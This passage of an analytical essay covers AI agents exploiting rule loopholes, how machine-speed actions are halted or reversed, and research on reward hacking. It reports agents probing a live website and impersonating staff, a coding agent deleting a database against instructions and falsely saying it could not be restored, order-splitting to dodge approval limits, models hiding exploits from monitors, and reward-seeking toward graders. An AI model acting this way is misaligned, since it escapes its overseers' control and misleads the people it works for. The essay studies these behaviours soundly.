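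Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In law, people normally learn from a ruling against a scheme that it is no longer worth trying. If agents respond to legal rulings as they did to these labels, publishing a ruling could spread the scheme as well as the warning against it. However, Vaid's agents were cheating on tests and faced no penalty comparable to a tax bill. The results suggest that loopholes could spread quickly among agents that share their work, which would shorten the doubling time and raise the public's loss.

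### Are agents already exploiting the law?

There is little public evidence of AI agents exploiting gaps in real laws or contracts on their own. Ringe and Folkerts used models to find flaws, but people directed the search and published the flaws rather than profiting from them. Most known incidents instead involve agents that exceeded their instructions or broke into systems. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a case from October 2026, in which agents taking part in an outside company's safety evaluation probed the research group's live website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff to try to get in.

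Larger collections of incidents do not fill this gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified user reports, including 622 of destructive actions, 237 of unauthorized access and 217 of reward hacking. The site has no category for exploiting a law or contract. It also draws on sources such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers are more likely to report problems like deleted files than the use of legal loopholes.

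The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI agents are not exploiting legal loopholes. A company that saves money through a lawful scheme has no reason to report it as an AI incident, and may want to keep the idea from competitors. Its tax return would not show that an agent designed the scheme.

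## Can actions taken at machine speed be halted and reversed?

People can reverse what software has done if somebody controls the records, knows who was involved and acts before the gains leave the system. Halting the software has fewer requirements, but it usually depends on an automatic limit set in advance, because a person who must first work out what is going wrong will be too slow. Stock markets, payment networks and blockchains have tried both on software that acted faster than its overseers could respond.

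### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. A joint government report traced the fall to a mutual fund company's automated sale of about $4.1 billion in stock-index futures on an already volatile day. Buyers withdrew, and in some stocks the only prices left were "stub quotes", such as a penny or $100,000, at which traders had never expected to trade. Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* gives the example of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares sold for $40 at 2:45 p.m., then for one cent, then for $41, all within a few minutes.

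That evening the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates American brokers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from those before the fall. They voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. But they let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The sale of a $40 share was cancelled only if the price was $16 or less, so someone who had sold one for $17 lost $23 and had no remedy.

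Nobody could have known about the 60% test in advance. The exchanges' rules let them cancel trades that were as little as 3% to 10% off, but also let them pick a higher threshold afterwards. The SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, criticized this process as unclear, and one exchange admitted that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement. The SEC then approved fixed thresholds. If an event affects 20 or more stocks, the exchanges cancel trades at least 30% off, and if it affects between five and 19, they cancel trades at least 10% off. One commenter pointed out a loophole in which a trader who wanted bad trades to stand could cause an erroneous trade in one extra stock and so raise the threshold from 10% to 30%.

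Cancelling a trade can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash and sells them ten minutes later at $38. If the exchanges cancel only the purchase, she has sold shares she does not own and must buy them at about $40. She loses about $2,000 instead of making $23,000. For this reason, four commenters asked the SEC to correct the prices of erroneous trades instead of cancelling them.

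The longer officials wait to cancel a trade, the more other trades come to depend on it. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* generally requires them to act within 30 minutes of learning about a trade, and by the start of the next trading day at the latest. A separate provision covers errors that last several days, such as trading based on wrong information about how many shares exist, but it does not apply to trades that have already settled.

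### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In July 2012 one of its technicians installed new software on seven servers but missed an eighth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held old code that could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling. On August 1, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

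People had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing an error message, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. The team removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. Under the rules written after the flash crash, when so many stocks were involved, a trade could be cancelled only if its price was off by at least 30%, and most of Knight's trades had moved prices much less than that. The rules made an exception for malfunctions only in an exchange's own systems. Knight therefore had to pay for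 its mistake, and the traders on the other side kept their gains.

This was harsh on Knight, which needed a rescue within days, but a firm that could cancel trades whenever its own software failed would cancel only the ones that lost money. The owner of an AI agent would be tempted to do the same if they could undo a purchase by blaming the agent.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, and this limit could have saved the firm if it had been connected to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second at a steady pace, so an automatic stop would have worked almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not show the limits. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for its lack of controls.

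### Automatic pauses

A very short pause can be enough to stop a rapid fall in prices. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the index futures for five seconds. Buyers came back, and futures prices stabilized soon after trading resumed. Many individual stocks had no similar safeguard and kept falling.

Stock markets now have price bands, which prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. With a 5% band around a price of $25, for example, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan, which sets the bands, allows the exchange to extend the pause. Circuit breakers stop trading across the whole market. According to *Stock Market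 Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. Falls of 7% stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

Because these bands prevent most trades at absurd prices, FINRA's rule no longer allows officials to review most trades made during regular hours. Markets have largely replaced correction after the fact with prevention, at least for extreme prices, but price bands don't stop a scheme that trades at normal prices.

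Pauses can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, the bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, which made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators abandoned the system.

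### Chargebacks and settlement delays

Card networks allow much more time for reversal. Suppose a customer pays an online shop for a chair that never arrives, and she complains to her bank. In a process called a chargeback, her bank refunds her and claims the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the chargeback by showing proof of delivery. If the banks cannot agree, the card network decides. Customers often have about 120 days to complain. If a shop looks risky, its bank may hold back part of its income for months to cover refunds.

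Chargebacks work because the network's rules bind every bank, and each bank knows its own customers. They also let a customer cheat by receiving the chair and claiming that she did not. Honest shops pass some of the cost of this abuse on in their prices.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse once somebody withdraws the money. In February 2016, thieves used the credentials of Bangladesh's central bank to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of these. They also recovered $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, after somebody noticed a misspelled name. But $81 million reached the Philippines, where the thieves moved it through casinos, and Bangladesh has recovered only part of it.

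In the United States, ordinary share trades settle one business day after the sale, which gives an exchange time to cancel a trade before the shares and the money change hands. Instant payment systems have no such delay, which is convenient for honest users but leaves very little time to catch a mistake.

### The DAO

A smart contract is a program that makes payments automatically on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under the fund's terms, the code overrode any description of it in ordinary language.

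On June 17, 2016, someone found that the fund paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance. By requesting another withdrawal before the update, the attacker took the same money repeatedly and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, called this a legitimate use of the code.

The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue about what to do. On July 20 most of them adopted new software that moved the stolen ether into a contract that let investors withdraw it. This is called a hard fork, because anyone who rejects the change can continue the old ledger separately. Some did, and the attacker kept the coins on that ledger, which is now known as Ethereum Classic.

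The fork took 33 days and required thousands of people to agree. In 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people, and the community never agreed on a fork to release it. Agreement may be easier to reach on smaller blockchains. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* mentions that Gnosis Chain used a fork to recover $9 million lost in a hack.

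### Is "the code allowed it" a defense in court?

Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO. The platform's software then counted his holdings as valuable collateral and let him borrow about $110 million from other users' deposits. Prosecutors say he never meant to repay it. He called this a legal trading strategy. Under a settlement with the platform's users, he returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

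A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in May 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) gives two reasons. Prosecutors had not connected the manipulation closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, and they had not proved the false statement needed for wire fraud. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and Subramanian found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button created a duty to repay. The software had measured the collateral's market value itself, so Eisenberg had not lied about it.

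The ruling did not establish that anything the code allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Mango's software had no bearing on whether Eisenberg had manipulated prices on other exchanges. Prosecutors have appealed the wire fraud acquittal, arguing that the platform's user guide did describe interest and repayment and that its algorithm was no different from the programs banks use to approve loans. No ruling on the appeal had been widely reported as of early December 2026.

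The defense succeeded again in November 2026. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno had exploited a bug in software used on Ethereum to take $25 million from other traders' bots in 12 seconds. A jury could not agree on a verdict, and a year later Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers because prosecutors had not shown that they made any false statement. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Clarke also observed that the trades did not take place on a regulated market that banned such conduct. She left open whether the brothers had committed crimes that prosecutors had not charged.

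A month earlier, another Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of stealing more than $53 million from the crypto exchange Uranium Finance (Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*). The main charge was computer fraud, and the defense had argued that the consultant did not "damage" the exchange (Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*). So far, the argument that the code permitted the conduct has worked best against charges that depended on a lie.

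An AI agent could easily take money from a badly designed platform without making a false statement. Platforms can protect themselves by publishing terms that state what users owe, which Mango Markets did not do. But a court order to repay is useful only if someone can find the money.

### What reversal requires

| Case | Who could reverse it | Were the gains still within reach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
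| Flash crash, 2010 | Exchanges and FINRA | Yes, the trades had not settled | 20,761 trades cancelled |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Exchanges | Yes | Trades cancelled in six stocks, since most prices were under the threshold |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | The banks handling the transfers | Only until the money reached the casinos | Most transfers stopped, $81 million paid out |
| The DAO, 2016 | Ethereum's users, acting together | Yes, for several weeks | Ether returned after 33 days |
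| Mango Markets, 2022 | Only the trader | No, he had withdrawn them | $67 million returned by agreement |

Reversal worked best where an operator controlled a central ledger, knew the parties and acted before they could move their gains elsewhere. The DAO had no central operator, and nobody knew who the attacker was, but the delay in its code kept the attacker from moving the gains before they could be reversed. Mango's operators paused their platform, but only after the money had gone. The exchanges could have reversed nearly all of Knight's trades, but their rules prohibited it.

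Tax authorities meet most of these conditions because they keep the records, know who the taxpayers are and can take money back years later. If an AI agent files thousands of aggressive tax returns in an hour, the lost tax is therefore easier to recover than money that an agent has moved between accounts, provided that the taxpayers can still pay when the authority demands it.

### Spending limits for AI agents

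AI agents mostly act through systems that other people run, such as banks and online shops. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that this already restrains them. A shop's server accepts only certain requests from outside software, and an agent cannot change which ones. They think such technical limits may be stronger than the penalties the law uses to discipline human agents. That seems right when an agent tries something the server forbids. The limits are less reassuring against loopholes, because Mango's software accepted all of Eisenberg's requests.

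Limits on amounts do not depend on anyone recognizing the loophole. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an AI shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. It also considers a human agent who is told to spend at most $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and would have to pay the extra $50. A software agent has no money of its own, so somebody else has to pay (who should pay is a question of liability, discussed later). A payment card with a $100 limit would avoid the question, since the bank would refuse the purchase.

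An agent can defeat a limit on each purchase by splitting its orders, like the employee who bought the furniture. A limit on its total spending per day is harder to get around. The most it can misspend is then

maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of $20,000 a day and a weekly check of the accounts, one agent can lose at most $140,000 between checks. But a company with 1,000 such agents could lose $140 million a week. The limit should therefore apply to the company's agents as a group, so that adding agents does not raise the total they can spend. A shared limit also stops the loss from doubling as the trick spreads among them. It does not help if the trick spreads to other companies, which have their own limits.

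A limit on the number of actions works like a spending limit for actions that cost nothing, such as filing complaints or sending emails. Both limits have to stop the agent automatically. Knight Capital had a limit too, but it did not automatically stop the firm's trading.

### Holding periods and escrow

A limit also blocks large honest purchases. A holding period lets them through after a delay, during which someone can object. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must cover any interest or charges that the delay costs the customer.

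Holding a payment is worthwhile if

p × a > d

where p is the chance that the payment is improper and a reviewer would catch it, a is the amount, and d is what the delay costs. Suppose p is one in 1,000. Holding a $20,000 payment is then worthwhile if the delay costs less than $20. For a $200 payment, the delay would have to cost less than 20 cents. It therefore makes sense to hold large payments and let most small ones through. Unusual payments, such as the first one to a new recipient, are also worth holding because p is higher.

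Delaying a payment does much more harm in some cases than in others. A company paying a regular supplier may not notice a day's wait, but a family could lose an apartment because the deposit arrived late. If agents negotiate with one another in seconds, a seller may prefer buyers whose payments are final. Businesses that choose safer agents would then lose deals to those that don't, unless banks or regulators impose the same delay on everyone.

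A hold also helps only if someone reviews the payment. A manager who gets 500 requests a day will probably approve them without reading them, much as Knight's staff ignored the 97 emails. A reviewer might recognize a strange payment in a minute but need a week with a lawyer to see what is wrong with a clever contract. Holding periods are therefore better at catching errors and theft than loophole exploitation.

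Escrow gives people more time to object without keeping the buyer waiting for the goods. The buyer's agent pays a third party, which releases the money to the seller only after delivery, or after a period for complaints. Until then, the gains from any trick can still be recovered. Some networks built on top of Ethereum hold withdrawals for about seven days so that anyone can challenge a false transaction. Users in a hurry can pay a firm to advance them the money and take on the risk. Honest users can therefore decide whether avoiding the delay is worth the fee.

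### Undoing what an agent did

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes building shared systems for agents, including rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions. This is often easy inside a single computer system. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, against its user's instructions. It then told the user, the investor Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. An owner should not have to rely on the agent's claims about what is reversible, and should keep the log and the backups where the agent cannot change them.

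Reversing an action that involves another organization requires that organization's agreement. Desai and Riedl imagine asking an agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora. If the user hates the plan, nobody can restore the world to its state an hour earlier, but the agent can cancel each booking. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed building long transactions this way, as a series of steps that are each paired with an action to compensate for them. The agent's log would record each booking and how to cancel it.

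The order of the steps matters, so a careful agent would reserve the refundable hotel first and pay for the non-refundable boat tour last. The law can help by requiring a cancellation period. American rules make airlines either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the passenger books at least a week before departure. Desai and Riedl would also have agents explain their actions so that users can tell when and how to reverse them. Users would need these explanations early enough in the cancellation period to act on them.

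Easy reversal can be abused, as chargebacks can. If a buyer's agent can cancel anything, it could reserve every hotel on the island and then cancel all but the cheapest. Hotels would respond with deposits or higher prices, which honest travelers would also have to pay.

### Withdrawing a model

If the fault lies in the model, its developer can replace the model for everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model flatter users and support their bad ideas. It had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, although some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore corrected the fault in about four days, in a product that some 500 million people used each week.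 Lenders, by contrast, needed years to add protection against J. Crew's maneuver to most new loans, because they had to negotiate it one contract at a time.

Governments can force a withdrawal too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. For those 19 days, no customer could use them for any purpose. A business whose agents depend on one model therefore needs a second one ready, though the replacement may behave differently in ways nobody has tested.

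Withdrawing a model stops further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. OpenAI could not undo decisions that people had made after the model praised them. Withdrawal is also a poor remedy for legal loopholes, since the next model can exploit the same gap in the tax code. It makes more sense when one model is unusually likely to exploit gaps without being asked.

### What nobody can undo

Some actions cannot be undone. If an agent emails a company's payroll file to the wrong person, the company can ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient may still remember what it said. Microsoft Outlook can recall messages, but generally only within the sender's own organization. If an agent controlling machinery injures a worker, compensation does not reverse the injury. Actions like these must be approved before the agent takes them, and the delay is easier to justify than it would be for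 a payment.

The same is true of releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot switch off those copies. In February 2023 Meta began giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people had already made copies.

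## Could AI agents be held to the purpose of a rule?

A company can judge its AI agent's actions by the purpose of a rule, much as a tax court judges a scheme, and can often cancel the result. Getting the agent to follow that purpose is harder. Developers can retrain it, but penalties in training sometimes teach a model to hide its exploits rather than stop using them.

### What developers tell their models about purpose

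OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave, and both companies want more than literal compliance. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, when instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of the higher-ranking ones. In the office with the 5,000-dollar limit, the business set the limit and an employee asked for the furniture, so a purchasing agent that follows the Model Spec should wait for a manager's approval, even if the furniture arrives late.

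Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says any other training or instruction the models receive should be consistent with the constitution in "both its letter and its underlying spirit". The constitution also asks Claude not to reason its way toward cheating when it works as an agent and runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a confirmation step that causes a delay. If Claude can't do the task as specified, it should report that instead of getting around a safeguard.

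Publishing these instructions does not ensure that models follow them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI uses to measure how far its own models fall short of its instructions.

The passages about spirit also concern the purposes of the developer and its customers, not the purposes of a legislature. If a company tells its agent to pay as little tax as possible, the spirit of that instruction may well be to look for loopholes. Both developers want their models to avoid crimes and serious harm to other people, but a lawful scheme that costs the treasury a small amount may involve neither.

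Reading a rule for its purpose can make the rule looser as well as stricter. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of an earlier version of the spec, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that models have to follow the spirit of rules to work well, but warned that this could go wrong as systems become more capable. An agent might decide that the spending limit exists to prevent waste, that these desks are a bargain, and that buying them without approval therefore serves the limit's purpose. Aristotle's equity let a judge depart from a rule's wording in either direction. It seems safer for an agent to use a rule's purpose only to add restrictions, and to get a person's agreement before doing anything the wording forbids.

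### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to follow public law. In high-stakes settings such as government, agents should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. The law would directly require agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law, among other duties, and would require developers to build agents that comply.

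They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They worry most about governments using such agents, because a henchman may be much more willing than a human official to carry out an unlawful order. Lawsuits afterwards are also a weak safeguard, since immunity often protects officials and the state.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

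This proposal covers only some lawful but abusive conduct. It asks agents to avoid illegal acts, and the three furniture orders break no law in a private office. But where the law contains an anti-abuse doctrine, following the law includes following the doctrine. An agent working for the toolmaker with the two euro bets should refuse to claim the loss, because the economic substance doctrine denies the deduction. Liberty Global's scheme would have been much harder to assess, since even the appeal judges disagreed about whether the doctrine applied. Somebody would have to decide how likely a court must be to reject a scheme before the agent refuses to carry it out. If the duties covered only the core of constitutional and criminal law, most tax schemes would fall outside them anyway.

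O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law". An agent without it would resemble the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only as a prediction of what courts will do to him. With good advice, he would use any loophole whose expected penalty was low enough. An agent that wants to obey the law would at least hesitate when the wording is unclear, but if it wants to obey only the wording, it may still use a clear gap in it.

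### A three-step test for a purchasing agent

A company doesn't need a new law to apply an anti-abuse test to its own agents. Suppose an employee asks a purchasing agent for twelve desks by Friday, at 1,000 dollars each. The only manager who can approve purchases above 5,000 dollars is away until Monday, so the agent places three orders of four desks. A second model could review the purchase by asking three questions adapted from Canada's test for tax avoidance:

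1. Was there a benefit? Yes. The agent avoided a review that would have made the desks late. It gained no money, but it completed its task.
2. Did the agent contrive the arrangement to get that benefit? Probably. It placed all three orders with the same shop within a minute, got no discount and paid two extra delivery charges.
3. Does the arrangement defeat the limit's purpose? Yes. The office wanted a second person to look at large purchases before it spent the money, and nobody did.

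The reviewing model would then treat the three orders as one $12,000 order, put them on hold and send them to the manager.

The second question is difficult in tax cases because a judge cannot see what the taxpayer would have done under different rules. With an agent, the company can often find out. It can give a copy of the agent the same request twenty times in a test system with no approval limit. If the copy nearly always places a single order, the limit probably caused the agent to split the order. This test is less reliable with models that can tell when they are being tested.

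The reviewer cannot answer these questions from the three orders alone. It needs the employee's original request, which shows that the office needed all twelve desks from the start. It also needs the orders that the company's other agents placed that month, in case several agents shared the work. The shop's stock and delivery terms would show whether there was an ordinary reason to split the order. The office also has to write down why the limit exists, because a reviewer that sees only "purchases above 5,000 dollars require approval" has to guess the purpose.

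Even with all this information, the reviewer could be too strict. It might treat a split order as evasion when three departments had each asked for four desks without knowing about the others, or when the shop accepted only small orders. It could also be too lenient if the agent spread the purchase over three shops and three weeks. The agent might also write in its log that separate deliveries reduce the risk of damage, and a reviewer that trusts such explanations will approve almost anything.

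Because most purchases are honest, even a good reviewer will raise many false alarms. Say a large company makes 10,000 purchases a week and 100 of them are abusive splits. If the reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest purchases, it flags 90 abusive purchases and 198 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are mistakes. That would be unacceptable if each flag led to a 40% penalty, but here a flag only sends the purchase to a manager. If each check takes five minutes, managers would spend 24 hours a week checking all 288. A company can therefore apply a vague standard to its agents more freely than a state can apply one to taxpayers.

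### Retraining as amendment

The reviewing model must also be trained, and the system that grades it can have gaps. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model to investigate other models, some of which had hidden instructions to misbehave. They first rewarded the auditor for findings that looked concerning, then for identifying the hidden behavior. The auditor exploited both graders by manufacturing alarming results or reporting conclusions it had not established.

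Rosu and Wang fixed this by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. They also had to include harmless models in the training, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, half of the training was for calibration. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6%, and its audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a much larger Anthropic model.

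Developers do the equivalent of amending a rule when they find an exploit by reading what the model did, then change the task or the grader and train again. For example, they might hide the tests that a coding agent has to pass, or stop it from editing them. The fix doesn't change older versions that customers are still using, just as a clause added to new loan contracts to block a loophole doesn't change existing loans.

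Delay can be harmful because a model may carry the habit of exploiting loopholes over to other tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes synthetic tests in which training a model to exploit graders on tasks where this did little harm raised its rate of successful exploitation on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks that required evading oversight.

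Developers can't always close the gap in the grader, so they sometimes add a monitor that penalizes exploits. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentives this creates. The agent earns a reward for completing its task and loses some when the monitor catches a violation. Training favors breaking the rule when

v − p × s > h

where v is the average reward from breaking the rule before any penalty, h is the average reward from following it, p is the chance that the monitor notices and s is the penalty.

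Suppose a coding agent earns one point when its program passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes. If a monitor catches 20% of shortcuts and subtracts two points for each, a shortcut earns 0.6 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.4, so training favors the shortcut. If the monitor caught 40% of shortcuts, a shortcut would earn only 0.2 and training would favor honest attempts. But if the agent then found a version of the shortcut that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that version would earn 0.8, and training would favor cheating again.

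Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. The agent comes to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its designers want. Training it separately to behave well may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

Google observed something similar by accident. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it writes while working on a problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words associated with exploiting the grader became 61% less frequent, but signs of exploitation in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of exploits that the model never mentioned rose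 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs fairly measure the number of exploits, then for every 100 exploits at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its exploits about as often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The first run was not part of any released model, but it suggests that punishing the purchasing agent for what a reviewer finds in its notes could lead it to mention fewer of its exploits there.

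### Learning the purpose or learning the grader

A model can also behave well in training for the wrong reason. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty will act the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They then trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what its grader and other authorities wanted.

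In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
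|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted it to, but its honesty depended much more on the grader than the earlier checkpoint's did. The researchers saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted.

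This makes retraining less dependable than amending a law. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add situations in which that goal leads to bad behavior, and to penalize the behavior. But a model that correctly predicts what the new grader will reward gets full marks, so training doesn't correct its goal. The model may only learn that graders check for split orders in this kind of test.

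The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where answers carry over to the next round in proportion to their reward, the equation is

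change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

For example, suppose a model tries to guess what the grader wants in 20% of its answers. Those answers receive an average reward of 0.6, and the others receive 0.5. The covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.016 and the average reward is 0.52, so the trait's share rises by about three percentage points, to 23%. If the rewards stay the same, the share reaches about 61% after ten rounds. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In the experiments in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, traits spread because they tended to accompany good answers, but a trait that appeared in no answers could not spread.

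Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A trick for one accounting task doesn't help in a chess game, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in both. *Physics of RL* reached the same conclusion with an earlier toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over. If this is right, developers can't rely on adding more kinds of tasks to teach a model what rules are for, because variety also makes it more useful to work out what the grader rewards.

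### What has reduced exploitation

Some repairs do work, at least partly. The simplest is to tell the model not to exploit the task. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of tests that Anthropic ran on its models, gives rates of exploitation on tasks with no honest solution:

| Model and task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
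| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer's screen and mouse | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen and mouse | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The instruction cut the newer model's exploitation rate by about half on coding tasks and by almost three-quarters on the others. It helped the older model much less, and on the screen-and-mouse tasks that model exploited loopholes more often with the instruction. Stating a rule's purpose seems worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but a company would need to test whether this works on the model it uses. The tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models exploit loopholes in ordinary work.

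Developers can also change how they describe an exploit during training. In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to exploit coding tests became more willing to sabotage research and cooperate with malicious users. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, this wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%, although the models still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time. The technique, called inoculation prompting, resembles Parliament creating a tax-exempt account, because people who use the account do not learn to defy the tax authority.

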